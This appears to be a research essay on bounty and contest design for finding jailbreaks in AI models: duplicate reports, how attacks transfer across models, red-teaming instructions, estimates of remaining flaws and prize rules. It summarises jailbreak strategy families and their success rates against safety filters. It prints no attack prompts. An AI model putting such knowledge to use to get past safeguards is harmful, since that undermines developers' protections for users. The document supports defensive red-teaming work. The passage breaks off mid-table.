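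Searchers could duplicate each other's work less when a few people do most of the searching, since each person knows what he has already tried. To see how often attacks repeated one another, Dziemian and colleagues represented the meaning of each successful attack as a list of numbers and linked attacks whose lists were very similar. They found five groups of nearly identical attacks that worked in at least three scenarios.

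The five groups contained 117 attacks. One person wrote all 63 attacks in the largest group, which worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. Three other people each wrote one of the next three groups, and nine people wrote the 19 attacks in the last group. So about 84% of these near-copies came from people repeating themselves, which takes little effort once an attack works. Counting similar attacks without considering who wrote them would have greatly exaggerated how often independent searchers reached the same result.

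This is the closest any of these studies comes to measuring overlap between searchers, but it covers only a small part of that overlap. It leaves out failed attempts, attacks that worked in only one or two scenarios, and attacks that exploit the same weakness with different wording. Dziemian and colleagues point out that the nine people in the last group may have reached similar attacks independently because they all knew the same published techniques.

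Overlap looks much greater when one compares broad strategies. Dziemian and colleagues used AI models to describe the strategies in each submission, sorted more than 150,000 descriptions into nearly 1,000 groups, and then reduced these to 27. The average attempt used about four of the 27, and the most common strategy appeared in roughly half of all attempts. The same attempts would have seemed far more varied with 1,000 categories.

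People may have had good reason to neglect some strategies. Only 0.6% of attempts switched between languages, and 1.9% of those succeeded, compared with 3.7% of attempts that used role-play or fiction. As in the earlier example with two attack families, it can make sense for people to crowd into the more promising one. But an average success rate doesn't measure how many new weaknesses a strategy reveals, and a neglected strategy could still expose flaws that the popular ones miss.

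For every model, successes rose roughly in proportion to attempts. This is weak evidence that further search would have kept finding new weaknesses, because someone who reuses a working attack in a new scenario adds another success without finding a new weakness. Dziemian and colleagues suggest that people did this, because successes against several models accelerated at some point, perhaps after somebody found an effective strategy. If each flaw had counted only once, and people had been using up a fixed stock of them, successes should have become rarer as the contest went on.

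### When are two jailbreaks the same?

Suppose a developer receives ten reports of successful jailbreaks. Four use role-play, three use rare languages, two spread a request over many messages, and one uses coded text. Two of the rare-language reports are identical. The table shows how the number of duplicates depends on what the developer counts as the same flaw.

| What counts as the same flaw | Distinct flaws | Duplicates | Duplicate rate |
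|---|---|---|---|
| Identical wording | 9 | 1 | 10% |
| Same technique | 4 | 6 | 60% |
| Same fix, if two broad changes stop all ten | 2 | 8 | 80% |
| Same fix, if each role-play jailbreak needs its own | 7 | 3 | 30% |

With a bounty of $1,000 for each distinct flaw, the developer would pay between $2,000 and $9,000 for the same ten reports, depending on how it groups them. Grouping by fix best reflects a report's social value, because a second report that leads to no further repair adds little. But the count then depends on repairs the developer has not yet made, as the last two rows show.

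Contest organisers usually group attacks by wording because a computer can compare texts automatically. The results depend on how similar two attacks must be to count as a match. On a scale where 1 is the closest match, Zou and colleagues linked attacks with a similarity above 0.9, while Dziemian and colleagues used 0.8. Zou and colleagues also required the linked attacks to be on different scenarios. This helps to find attacks that work widely, but it is a poor way to find two people who reported the same flaw in the same scenario.

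The classifier bounty gives some idea of how prompts would group by fix. Sharma and colleagues tried a random sample of its prompts on versions of the model with different safeguards. About 14% succeeded against the model with its ordinary safety training. Adding a filter on what users write reduced this to 2%, and adding a second filter on the model's answers reduced it to 0.5%. The first filter alone cut successes by about six-sevenths, so a developer who grouped the successful prompts by fix might treat most of them as one family.

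Grouping jailbreaks by fix makes sense only for fixes that a developer could deploy without refusing too much ordinary traffic. Otherwise all jailbreaks would belong to a single family, because refusing every request would stop them all. The filters that participants attacked would have refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Anthropic's Claude website. An improved version stopped more of the sampled prompts while refusing about 1.7% of ordinary traffic, although nobody had designed attacks specifically against it.

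Chance complicates any count of duplicates, because the same attack can work once and fail the next time. When Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks on the same models, many failed, though at least half worked again on the Claude and GPT models. Suppose two people independently try the same attack, which works half the time. Both succeed a quarter of the time, and exactly one succeeds half the time. The developer therefore sees a duplicate in only one-third of the cases where it receives any report, even though the two people always did the same work.

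Chance also makes it harder to tell whether a fix has stopped an attack. If the attack used to work half the time, it must fail five times in a row before the developer can be reasonably sure the fix made the difference, because five attempts on an unchanged model would all fail only 3% of the time. An attack that worked one time in ten would have to fail 29 times in a row before the chance of this happening without a fix fell below 5%. Checking several possible fixes against thousands of stored attacks would therefore take a great many automated tests.

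### One search, several models

People who search different models may also duplicate one another's work. If two models share a weakness, their developers may each pay for its discovery and count it as a new flaw. To test how much models' weaknesses overlap, Dziemian and colleagues tried 2,679 successful attacks from the contest on all 13 models and two others.

Attacks that broke strong models often worked on other models too. Of the 44 attacks in the set that had broken Claude Opus 4.5, between 44% and 81% succeeded on each of the other models. Attacks that broke weak models rarely worked on strong ones. None of the attacks that had broken Qwen3 VL, one of the weakest models, succeeded on Opus, although 25% to 64% of them worked on other vulnerable models. Zou and colleagues had found the same asymmetry a year earlier, and strong similarities between models from the same developer.

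Searching a strong model therefore partly covers weaker ones, but searching a weak model reveals little about strong ones. However, successes against a strong model take far more work. About 1 in 200 attempts succeeded against Opus 4.5, compared with about 1 in 12 against Gemini 2.5 Pro. A prize for the total number of successes so rewards people for attacking weak models, where their discoveries are least useful to everyone else. Both contests hid the models' names, but participants could still notice which models were easy to attack.

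These transfer rates may be somewhat too high, because participants could adapt an attack that had worked on one model for use on another. They also come from trying each attack only once on each model, and the Opus figures rest on only 44 attacks. Even when models share a weakness, each developer still has to repair its own model, and a discovery on one model helps the others only if their developers hear of it.

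### Do organisers steer people towards the same failures?

A contest's organisers largely decide where participants look for failures. Sharma and colleagues gave all 183 active participants the same ten questions, and everyone in the agent contests worked on the same scenarios. Even in a more open exercise, the wording of the instructions could lead people towards some failures and away from others.

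*On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reviews 228 red-teaming exercises and methods, 38 of which relied on people and 190 on automated tools. The instructions ranged from a single sentence to more than 500 words, and from a request to find any harmful behaviour to a detailed list of what counted as harmful. Feffer and colleagues then took five sets of instructions from real exercises and rewrote each in nine ways, naming one of three kinds of harm at one of three levels of detail. They had an AI model produce 100 attacks from each of the 45 versions and tried the attacks on five target models.

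After they had excluded failed runs, 20,812 of the 22,500 attempts remained. Success rates varied with the instructions:

| Feature of the instructions | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Harm named broadly / in some detail / very specifically | 18.3% / 16.1% / 17.3% |
| Short / medium / long | 18.0% / 14.9% / 19.2% |
| With examples / without | 21.7% / 14.4% |
| With definitions of harm / without | 15.1% / 18.7% |

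A typical difference between kinds of harm changed the odds of success by a factor of 1.24, almost as much as a typical difference between target models (1.31). An organiser who names only one kind of harm may therefore learn little about the others, however many people take part.

The evidence on examples and definitions is weaker. Feffer and colleagues did not add or remove either one on its own, so some other difference between the five original texts could explain the results. The simulations involved no people, and human searchers might follow instructions less closely than an AI model does.

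The results measure how often attacks succeeded, so they don't show whether the instructions made the attacks more alike. Examples could raise the success rate and still reduce coverage if everyone imitated them. Suppose 20 people search for the same flaw, and each person's chance of finding it equals the success rate in the table. Without examples, each has a 14.4% chance, and if they search independently, somebody finds the flaw 95.5% of the time. With examples, each has a 21.7% chance. But if each person uses the same shared attack more than about 39% of the time, the group is less likely to find the flaw than without examples.

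An organiser could test whether examples increase duplication by giving them to a random half of the participants and comparing how many different fixes each half's attacks would require. If the half with examples had more successful attacks, but those attacks would require fewer different fixes, the examples would have increased duplication.

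## When is finding the same flaw twice worth the cost?

The agent contests produced dozens of successful attacks for each one a developer would have needed, but some repetition is useful. More searchers usually find a flaw sooner, and the overlap between their findings helps a developer estimate how many flaws remain. A duplicate report can also suggest that attackers would find the flaw easily, or confirm that an unreliable attack works. Each benefit shrinks as repetition grows.

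### Finding the flaw before an attacker does

Suppose n defenders and m attackers are looking for the same flaw, each searching at the same rate. Everyone is then equally likely to find it first, as in the race model that Oyama and colleagues use, so the defenders win with probability n/(n + m).

The table assumes five attackers. Its last column also assumes that a lone searcher would need 100 weeks on average to find the flaw, and that attackers who find it can use it until a defender finds it too.

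| Defenders | Chance that a defender is first | Gain per extra defender | Average time attackers can use the flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50% | 10 points | 10 weeks |
| 15 | 75% | 2.5 points | 1.7 weeks |
| 45 | 90% | 0.5 points | 0.2 weeks |

If losing the race costs society $1 million, a sixth defender is worth about $45,000, a sixteenth about $12,000 and a forty-sixth about $2,000. If each defender costs $10,000, the efficient number is 17. The last column suggests an extra benefit, because defenders who lose the race can still cut the attack short. Oyama and colleagues assume that the developer notices the first attack and repairs the flaw at once, in which case that benefit disappears.

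Attackers may also find the flaw while the developer is repairing it. In the same example, they have an 18% chance of doing so during a four-week repair. With 45 defenders, the chance of finding and fixing the flaw before any attacker finds it therefore falls from 90% to 74%. Doubling the number of defenders would raise it to 78%, but halving the repair time would raise it to 81%.

Each report is also less valuable when more defenders are searching. In *The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs* (2023), a report's value depends partly on whether attackers would have exploited the flaw before another defender reported it. With five defenders and five attackers, there is a 56% chance that an attacker would have been the next to find a flaw that a defender reports. With 45 defenders and five attackers, the chance is 10%.

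### Estimating how many flaws remain

Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking some, releasing them, and counting the marked fish in a second catch. Developers can use the same method, called capture-recapture, to estimate the number of flaws in a model by having two teams search independently and counting the flaws that both find.

Suppose one team finds 40 flaws, the other finds 30, and 12 appear on both lists. The second team has found 12 of the first team's 40, or 30%. If it is equally good at finding the flaws that the first team missed, its 30 flaws are also 30% of the total:

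40 × 30 / 12 = 100

Together the teams have found 40 + 30 − 12 = 58 flaws, so about 42 remain. The estimate is imprecise because chance has a large effect on an overlap of only 12. The total could plausibly be from about 65 to 130.

Shared tools make the estimate too low. If both teams use the same scanner, the overlap might be 20 instead of 12. The formula then gives a total of 60, of which the teams have found 50. The developer would think that only 10 flaws remain, when 50 do.

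The estimate can be too low even if the teams share nothing, because some flaws are easier to find than others. Suppose there are 50 easy flaws, which each team finds 60% of the time, and 100 hard ones, which each finds 10% of the time. Each team can expect to find 40 flaws, with 19 in common. The formula gives a total of about 84, but the true total is 150, and most of the missing flaws are hard ones.

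Dividing the work has the opposite effect. Two teams that search different parts of a product will have few findings in common, so the formula will give too high a total, or none at all if the overlap is zero. But the teams may find more flaws. In the first example, they found 58 different flaws, 12 of them twice. The estimate relied on those 12 duplicates, but the same work could have uncovered as many as 70 flaws if the teams had searched different parts. A developer could reduce duplication by letting the teams overlap in only one area, although the estimate would then cover only that area.

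The method is harder to apply to jailbreaks because the estimated total depends on what counts as one flaw. Suppose the teams' 40 and 30 findings are jailbreaks, and only one has the same wording on both lists. Counting by wording gives an estimated total of 1,200. If the first team's jailbreaks belong to eight attack families and the second team's to six of the same eight, counting by family gives an estimated total of eight, all already found. The second estimate would be reassuring only if the developer had grouped the jailbreaks correctly and a single fix would stop every jailbreak in a family.

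Randomness in whether an attack works distorts the estimate less. If every attack works only half the time, so that the teams report 20 and 15 flaws with three in common, the formula still gives 100, though with much more uncertainty. But if some attacks are more reliable than others, the reliable ones will dominate the overlap and the estimate will again be too low. The developer also has to keep the model and its safeguards unchanged until both teams have finished, or the teams will be sampling different sets of flaws.

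### Does finding flaws reduce harm?

In *Is finding security holes a good idea?* (2004), Rescorla questioned whether finding and fixing more flaws in ordinary software necessarily benefits the developer. When a company publishes a fix, attackers learn about the flaw and can use it against anyone who hasn't installed the fix. If the finder stays silent, there may be no attacks unless an attacker discovers the flaw independently.

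Rescorla compared the expected costs. Reporting a flaw leads to public exploitation, which costs C_public. Staying silent costs nothing if nobody rediscovers the flaw. If an attacker does, a period of private exploitation costs C_private, and the public phase follows when the secret gets out. With p as the probability of rediscovery, reporting reduces the expected cost of attacks only if

p × (C_private + C_public) > C_public

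Private exploitation has to do more damage than public exploitation if p is 50%, and more than nine times as much if p is 10%. This comparison already favours reporting, because Rescorla assumed that only attackers would rediscover flaws.

He expected p to be low because he thought searchers drew flaws more or less at random from a large pool. His data could not rule out a constant rate of discovery over long periods, which would mean searchers were barely reducing the pool. He acknowledged that if people tended to find flaws in the same order, someone else would soon find a flaw that its first finder had kept secret.

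Others disputed the assumption of random discovery straight away. When Rescorla (2004) defended *Is finding security holes a good idea?* on a cryptography mailing list, Thor Lancelot Simon objected that in his experience people often found the same bugs. Rescorla agreed that the question needed more study. In a passage quoted by Simon (2004), he asked why obvious errors persisted for so long in popular programs if two people auditing the same code would find the same ones. One possible answer is that nobody had audited that code carefully, in which case the persistence of those errors is little evidence of how often two auditors would find the same ones.

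Ozment's 2005 paper, *The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting*, used Microsoft's security bulletins from 2002 to 2004 to measure how often people independently find the same flaw. Of the 182 flaws for which Microsoft credited an outside finder, 14 (7.7%) were each reported independently by two or three people before the fix came out. Ozment checked with the finders or their published reports that they had not worked together. He suggested that people find the same flaws partly because they use similar tools and rush to look for each newly discovered type of flaw.

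Ozment also studied OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and found signs that searchers were running out of flaws to find. Two statistical models fitted the data acceptably, but one estimated that about 11 flaws remained and the other about four. He later replaced this analysis with a larger one, in which the decline in discoveries began later and was slower.

Ozment showed that rediscovery was too common to ignore, but not that reporting reduced harm. If 7.7% were the full probability of rediscovery, private exploitation would have to do about 12 times as much damage as public exploitation for reporting to reduce harm overall. The full probability is likely higher, because Microsoft usually repaired flaws in less than three months and he could not count rediscoveries after a repair. But he counted only people who reported flaws, and attackers may look for different ones.

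Rescorla's objection is weaker for AI models that run only on the developer's servers, because the developer can change the safeguard for everyone at once. If the developer also keeps the attack secret, C_public is close to zero, and even a small chance of rediscovery justifies reporting. The objection still largely applies to models that people download, since old copies stay in use. Publishing a jailbreak can do harm in either case, because many attacks also work on other developers' models.

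### How often do people rediscover software flaws?

Two larger studies appeared in 2017. *Taking Stock*, by Herr, Schneier and Morris, examined 2,679 mostly serious flaws in four software projects and counted those that at least two separate parties had reported. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, by Ablon and Bogart, used data on just over 200 exploits (code that takes advantage of a flaw) that a private research group had collected between 2002 and 2016. It measured how often somebody else found and disclosed the underlying flaw.

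| Study and software | Flaws | Share rediscovered | Period in which rediscovery could count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ozment, Microsoft | 182 | 7.7% | Until the repair, usually under three months |
| Herr and colleagues, Chrome | 1,798 | 10.8% | Until the flaw became public |
| Herr and colleagues, Firefox | 472 | 14.0% | Until the flaw became public |
| Herr and colleagues, Android | 352 | 21.9% | Until the flaw became public |
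| Herr and colleagues, OpenSSL | 57 | 3.5% | Until the flaw became public |
| Ablon and Bogart, private exploits | Just over 200 | 0.9% / 5.8% / 40% | 90 days / one year / 14 years |

The gap remains when the periods are the same. Within 90 days, the rediscovery rate was 9.5% for Chrome and 20.2% for Android, but only 0.9% for the private exploits. The private group collected flaws for use in attacks, and may have searched in different places and used different methods from people who report flaws to a company. Ablon and Bogart also could not see flaws that other private groups had found and kept secret, so their figures are closer to a rate of public discovery than to the chance that anyone else knew.

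Herr and colleagues counted a rediscovery whenever any two parties found the same flaw, even if one was the software's own developer. Their rates probably miss some rediscoveries, because few people report a flaw once its fix is public. Rediscoveries can also go uncounted because of poor records. Two groups found Heartbleed, a severe flaw in the encryption library OpenSSL, within days of each other in 2014, but OpenSSL's records list only one of them.

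Automated tools can also make rediscovery look more common than it is. In the first version of their paper, from July 2017, Herr and colleagues estimated a rediscovery rate of 15% to 20% within a year. They lowered their estimates after finding that many apparent duplicates in Chrome's records were repeated reports by Google's own testing system or by the same person. An AI developer would need a similar check before treating reports from 100 copies of one agent as 100 independent discoveries.

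These rates can't be compared directly with the Bugcrowd records, in which duplicates made up more than 60% of valid reports, because that figure is a share of reports and these rates are shares of flaws. Herr and colleagues count each flaw once, however many people report it. One flaw in their data had 11 duplicates, which would count as 11 duplicates among 12 reports but as only one rediscovered flaw.

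These measurements all predate the spread of AI tools that search for flaws, so they are a poor guide to current rates. In April 2026 Jeremy Stanley, who handles vulnerability reports for open-source software, wrote that he was tempted to assume others could easily find any flaw a researcher had found with a language model. He therefore doubted the value of an embargo, a period of secrecy while developers prepare a fix. His comment, like Torvalds's complaint about the Linux kernel, reports a maintainer's experience but includes no measured rate.

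### Using duplicates to set priorities

If attackers are likely to find what other searchers find, duplicates can help a developer decide what to fix first. *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* (ROI AI, 2026) called them "a good signal for prioritization" in reply to maintainers' complaints about AI-assisted reports. The company also doubted that duplicates were common, because a major project had not yet rejected any of its dozen or so reports as duplicates. That is weak evidence, since even if one in ten such reports were a duplicate, a dozen would contain none about 28% of the time.

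The 2017 data give some support to the argument about priorities. Of the Chrome flaws that Herr and colleagues studied, 10.8% had at least one duplicate, and about 20% of those had another. The figures were 14% and about 30% for Firefox, and 22% and about 30% for Android. A flaw that two people have found is therefore more likely than average to be found again, even though less time usually remains before the repair.

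A few duplicates provide most of this information. Suppose a fifth of reported flaws are easy to find and average two duplicates in the first month, while the rest average 0.2. The table shows how the probability that a flaw is easy to find changes with the number of duplicates.

| Duplicates in the first month | Probability that the flaw is easy to find |
|---|---|
| 0 | 4% |
| 1 | 29% |
| 2 | 81% |
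| 3 | 98% |

If two duplicate reports are enough to make a developer repair a flaw urgently, a tenth duplicate adds almost nothing, but triaging it still costs $200 in the earlier example. Waiting for duplicates before starting work on a severe flaw would also be a mistake, because the next person to find it may be an attacker.

Shared tools distort this signal less than they distort capture-recapture estimates. If two people find a flaw with the same public scanner, an attacker can run that scanner too. Herr and colleagues counted such cases as rediscoveries partly for this reason. But Ablon and Bogart point out that people who use the same technique may all find a flaw that is otherwise very hard to detect. Participants in an invited bounty might also find the same jailbreak because the developer gave them access or instructions that attackers lack, in which case their duplicates would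 exaggerate the danger.

### Confirming that an unreliable attack works

A second report can also help when the developer is unsure whether the first was correct. If staff have the exact prompt, they can usually check more cheaply by rerunning it many times. Another person's search is more useful when staff cannot recreate the conditions, perhaps because the attack depends on a long conversation or on tools connected to the finder's account.

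Suppose that 30% of the reports that staff cannot reproduce describe real flaws. Suppose also that someone else will independently report the same flaw within a month 20% of the time if it is real, and 1% of the time if the first report was a mistake. A second report then raises the probability that the flaw is real from 30% to 90%, and a third raises it to more than 99%.

The second report is much less convincing if both people relied on the same AI tool to judge whether the attack had worked. If the tool's errors increase the chance of a repeated mistake from 1% to 10%, the second report raises the probability that the attack works to only 46%. The developer would learn more by paying one person to test the attack with a different tool than by waiting for more reports from people using the same one.

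## How should prizes be divided, and what should they reward?

In the earlier free-entry example, a developer gets 23 people to search by offering $25,600 for the first report of a flaw. Each search costs $1,000 and succeeds one time in ten. The developer could pay the 23 people in other ways. If the searchers don't mind risk, each payment rule costs about $23,000 on average, because each person has to expect to recover the $1,000 they spend. But the rules differ in who bears the risk, where people look, and what happens when the number of flaws changes.

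| Payment rule | Who joins | Where people look | Cost to the developer | Closest example so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First report takes all | Anyone whose expected winnings cover the cost | Mostly the likeliest places | At most one bounty per flaw | Anthropic's and Google's security bounties |
| Equal shares among finders | About as many, with less risk for each | The same places, with less hurry | The same | None |
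| Fixed pool shared by severity | Depends mainly on the size of the pool | The most severe flaws, if the grading is right | Known in advance | The agent contests, which had fixed pools but rewarded numbers of successes |
| Payment for hours | As many as the developer hires | Where the developer sends them | Owed even if nobody finds anything | Hired testing firms |
| Retainer plus bonus | As many as the developer invites | Assigned or free | Partly fixed | Anthropic's invited bounty, where the retainer is free access to the model |

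### What changes when the payment rule changes

If finders split the $25,600 equally, each searcher has a 10% chance of receiving about $10,000, instead of a 3.9% chance of receiving everything. Expected income is the same, but actual income is steadier, and nobody gains by rushing. But equal shares are easier to abuse. A finder with one rival can raise his share from half to two-thirds by getting a friend to send the same report.

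If every finder received the full $10,000 instead of a share, a newcomer's expected income would no longer fall as others joined, so the developer would have to limit the number of searchers itself. Searchers would also have no reason to avoid looking where others look. When a flaw is in one of two families, with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4, two people who must share the prize can settle into different families, but both would choose the likelier one if each were paid in full.

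A fixed prize pool works better than a fixed bounty per flaw as the number of remaining flaws falls. In the earlier example with three flaws, a bounty of $11,700 per flaw attracted 34 people at the start, but only three once the developer had fixed two of the flaws. A pool of $34,000 also attracts 34 people at the start, and it still attracts about 33 when one flaw is left, because whoever finds that flaw wins the whole pool. That is more than the efficient number, 23, but much closer to it than three is.

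A pool's drawback is that searchers reduce one another's payments even when they find different flaws. If one person has found a severe flaw and another reports a different, equally severe one, the first person's payment drops from $34,000 to $17,000, even though the developer has learned something new. Participants also earn more by splitting one jailbreak into several reports, so the developer has to group reports carefully.

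Paying searchers for their time has the greatest advantage over a bounty when they are cautious. If each has savings of only $10,000, the developer must offer a bounty of about $124,000 to attract 23 of them, as calculated earlier, and can expect to pay out $112,000. Paying them for their time instead costs $23,000. Adding a retainer of $500 each, which covers half the cost of searching, reduces the bounty needed to about $25,800 and the expected total, including the retainers, to $34,700.

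The usual objection to paying for time is that the buyer can't see how hard people work. *Digging for Golden Carrots* (Taylor 1995) gives this as a reason to hold research tournaments, along with the difficulty of proving the quality of results in court. The objection applies less to hosted AI models, because the developer can read every prompt. Still, someone can send a thousand prompts without thinking about them, which is a reason to keep some bonus for success.

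### One prize or several?

In *Crowdsearch*, Gersbach and colleagues also consider ranking the finders at random and dividing a fixed sum into a first prize, a second prize and so on. They prove that a single prize gives the highest chance of finding the flaw. A second prize does less to attract people because the organiser pays it only if at least two of them succeed.

The organiser may still prefer to divide the money. In one of their examples, there are two invitees, and each one's search cost is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. Anyone who searches will certainly find the flaw. Finding it is worth 2 to the organiser, who has set aside 1 for prizes.

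| | Single prize of 1 | Prizes of 0.75 and 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| Invitee searches if his cost is below | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Chance of finding the flaw | 89% | 84% |
| Expected payments | 0.89 | 0.72 |
| Organiser's expected gain | 0.89 | 0.96 |
| Searchers' expected profit | 0.44 | 0.36 |

The organiser gains 0.07 from the split and the searchers lose 0.08, so together they are slightly worse off. The split helps the organiser only because a prize of 1 was more than it wanted to offer. A single prize of about 0.86 would give it the same 84% chance of success as the split, for the same expected payments. Gersbach and colleagues point out that an organiser who can choose the total freely loses nothing by offering one prize.

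This result depends on searchers being indifferent to risk and on every find being equally good. If jailbreaks differ in severity and luck strongly affects who finds the most severe one, the case for several prizes may be stronger. Drugov and Ryvkin (2018), in *Tournament Rewards and Heavy Tails*, find that a single prize produces the most total effort when extreme luck is rare, but that dividing the prize money works better when extreme luck is common.

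### Using prices to redirect search

Bounty sizes can also move searchers from one attack family to another. In the earlier example with probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, both searchers chose role-play and nobody tried rare languages. With a $10,000 bounty, each expects $3,500 from sharing role-play and would expect $3,000 from searching rare languages alone. Raising the bounty for rare languages by more than one-sixth makes searching them alone the better option. At $12,000, it yields an expected $3,600, so once the two searchers have split up, neither gains by switching. Coverage rises from 70% to 100%, and the developer's expected payout rises from $7,000 to $10,600.

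However, two strangers may never reach that split. If each chooses at random, with the same odds as the other, a rare-language bounty of $12,000 leads each to pick role-play 98% of the time, and coverage is only 71%. The developer's best offer to such strangers is about $17,800, which leads each to pick role-play 70% of the time and raises coverage to 79%.

The right bounty is also sensitive to what searchers believe. If they put the chance of role-play at 75%, the bounty for rare languages has to rise by more than half, and at 80% it has to more than double. When success is uncertain, the developer also needs to know how hard the search is and how many people are searching. In the example with 20 searchers who each succeed one time in ten, the best division was 14 on role-play and six on rare languages. A premium of one-sixth would move only two people to rare languages, and moving six would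 take a premium of between 58% and 72%.

Even with the right price, the developer has to decide which bounty each report qualifies for. Someone with a working role-play jailbreak could translate it into a rare language to collect the higher payment. Products are easier to tell apart than attack families, which may be why the real examples base rewards on products. Google's 2024 increase was largest for flaws in its most sensitive products, and OpenAI's bonus pools reward people for testing newly launched features.

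A cheaper way to separate the two searchers is to pay less for joint discoveries. If each receives less than about 43% of the bounty, instead of half, when both find the flaw, they can settle on searching different families without any premium. The developer would have to treat reports that arrive within some period of each other as joint, which would reduce the first finder's reward even though they had done nothing wrong.

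Assigning areas avoids most of these calculations. If the developer sends one person to each family, coverage is 100% for an expected payout of $10,000. The developer needs to know which areas are worth searching but not what the searchers believe. But a coordinator who assigns areas blindly wastes the searchers' knowledge, as in Nakajima's example with 16 boxes.

A temporary exclusive right lets searchers use that knowledge. Someone who thinks rare languages are promising could claim them for two weeks, during which nobody else would earn a bounty there. With two searchers who are certain to succeed in the right family, this again gives full coverage. But it would work poorly for hard jailbreaks. In the example with 20 searchers, coverage falls from 68% to 10% if only one person may search each family. It would be better to limit the number of people in each family, and to have their places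 expire so that nobody can hold one without using it.

Spreading people out also lowers the chance of success if one approach later turns out to be the right one. Lemus and Temnyalov (2022) make this point in *Diversification in Contests* about contests where nobody knows beforehand which technology is best. If the flaw was in role-play, 20 people searching there would have had an 88% chance of finding it, while 14 would have had a 77% chance.

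### When to limit the number of entrants

Most bounties reward any valid report, but some contests reward the best result by a deadline. In Taylor's model of such a contest, researchers pay to enter and then pay for each attempt to find something better. Taylor concludes that the sponsor should limit entry, because each researcher tries less hard as the number of contestants grows. This result and a similar one by Ozdenoren and Erkurt apply more to a prize for the most severe jailbreak than to a standing bounty.

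*Auctioning Entry into Tournaments* (Fullerton and McAfee, 1996) gives a condition under which admitting two entrants minimises the sponsor's cost. In its model, each entrant pays a fixed cost to take part and then chooses how much to search. An entrant's chance of winning equals their share of the total effort. The sponsor wants a given amount of total effort and can charge for entry. The condition is that the most expensive entrant's cost, relative to the average, does not fall as more people join.

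Suppose the sponsor wants 20 units of effort, each unit costs an entrant $1,000, and preparing to take part costs each entrant $2,000. With two entrants, a prize of $40,000 produces this effort and leaves each an expected profit of $8,000. The sponsor can recover that profit by charging each an $8,000 entry fee, so its net cost is $24,000. With ten entrants, a prize of about $22,200 produces the same effort, but competition leaves entrants with too little to cover their preparation costs. The sponsor has to pay each of them about $1,800 to take part, which brings its total cost to $40,000. This is $16,000 more than with two entrants because eight more people have to prepare.

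In this model, a unit of effort is equally useful whoever supplies it. That might be roughly true of automated tools built on similar AI models, but not of human jailbreakers, who differ in their methods. Even within the model, selling places isn't a reliable way to pick the best entrants. Fullerton and McAfee show that in a standard auction, for some distributions of costs, people with higher costs bid at least as much as people with lower costs.

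Evidence from real contests is more mixed than the theory of limited entry suggests. *Performance responses to competition across skill levels in rank-order tournaments* (Boudreau, Lakhani and Menietti) examines 2,775 contestants in 755 software algorithm contests that assigned them to groups at random. Most performed worse when they faced more rivals, but the most skilled performed better. If only a few exceptional people can find a universal jailbreak, a larger field may do less harm than the average response implies. However, these contestants were writing algorithms, not searching for flaws.

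### When to hide successes and share the prize

Searchers may give up because they begin to doubt there is anything to find. *Contests for Experimentation* (Halac, Kartik and Liu, 2016) studies how an organiser should respond. In its model, a project is feasible either for everyone or for no one, and each contestant becomes more pessimistic after failing. The organiser gains nothing from successes after the first. It chooses how to divide the prize and whether to announce successes during the contest.

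Their two-round version shows why the two decisions should be made together. Suppose a universal jailbreak exists with probability 0.5. If it does, each of two people has a 0.6 probability of finding it in any round of searching. A round costs $1,000 and the prize is $11,000.

If the organiser announces every success and pays only the first, both people search in the first round. If neither succeeds, both know that two searches have failed, and the chance that the jailbreak exists drops to 14%. Even someone with no rival would expect only $910 from another round, so both stop. The chance that at least one of them finds the jailbreak is 42%.

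Now suppose the organiser announces nothing until the end and divides the prize equally among all finders. Someone who fails in the first round knows only about his own failure, and puts the chance that the jailbreak exists at 29%. If he finds it, he will receive 58% of the prize on average. Another round is therefore worth about $1,090 to him, so he continues. The chance of success rises to 49%.

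Hiding successes without sharing the prize has the opposite effect, because a searcher who might already have lost the whole prize has less reason to continue. The table shows the smallest prize that keeps both searchers working for two rounds, or until they learn that someone has succeeded.

| Rule | Prize needed | Expected payout |
|---|---|---|
| Successes announced, first finder takes all | $17,300 | $8,400 |
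| Successes hidden, first finder takes all | $20,800 | $10,200 |
| Successes hidden, finders share equally | $10,100 | $4,900 |

Halac and colleagues prove more generally that if the first finder takes the whole prize, the organiser does best to announce successes. Bounty programmes that pay only the first reporter and keep reports secret use the combination in the middle row, the most expensive of the three. There may be good reasons for secrecy, such as keeping an unrepaired flaw from attackers, but a developer could announce that someone has met a challenge without saying how.

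Whether an organiser should hide successes and share the prize depends on how much a late finder could still earn. Halac and colleagues compare contests that never pay a later finder more than an earlier one. They find that hiding successes and dividing the prize equally is best if someone who knew that all his rivals had already succeeded would still search for an equal share. If he would stop on learning that just one rival had succeeded, the organiser should announce successes and pay only the first finder. In between, the organiser should divide the prize equally and announce nothing until a set number of people have succeeded.

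The saving goes mainly to the organiser. In the example, both contests have the same chance of success, but the hidden one uses an average of 3.4 searches and the public one, with a $17,300 prize, uses 3.2. The hidden contest uses more because people keep looking when they don't know that someone has already succeeded. If the developer can afford the larger prize, society is slightly better off with the public contest. Hiding successes makes more sense when the developer's budget is small compared with the harm the jailbreak could do.

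A set challenge with a deadline, such as OpenAI's five biological questions, is fairly close to this model. Open-ended jailbreak search is further from it, because one person's failure with role-play is little evidence of whether a coded message would work. Halac and colleagues note that announcing successes and paying only the first would be best if contestants' approaches were unrelated. Sharing the prize also requires the developer to recognise when two finders are one person with two accounts.

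### Planting a flaw to encourage search

A developer can also plant a flaw that people are more likely to find and offer a prize for it, as Gersbach, Pitsuwan and Blieske (2024) propose in *Artificial Bugs for Crowdsearch*. The planted flaw has no value to the developer, but it raises the expected reward for searching, so more people search and some of them find real flaws.

They prove that one planted flaw is enough. Its only purpose is to attract searchers, so the developer should put all the money for planted flaws on the one easiest to find. They also prove that planting helps only if the developer wants more searchers than it can attract by spending its whole prize budget on real flaws. This is more likely when finding real flaws is valuable and they probably exist, or when the budget is small.

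If one unit is taken as $10,000, one of their examples has two invitees whose costs are spread evenly between $0 and $10,000. A real flaw exists with 50% probability. If it does, each searcher has a 50% chance of finding it, and finding it is worth $20,000 to the developer. The developer can promise at most $5,000 in prizes.

| | All $5,000 for the real flaw | $3,400 for the real flaw, $1,600 for a planted one |
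|---|---|---|
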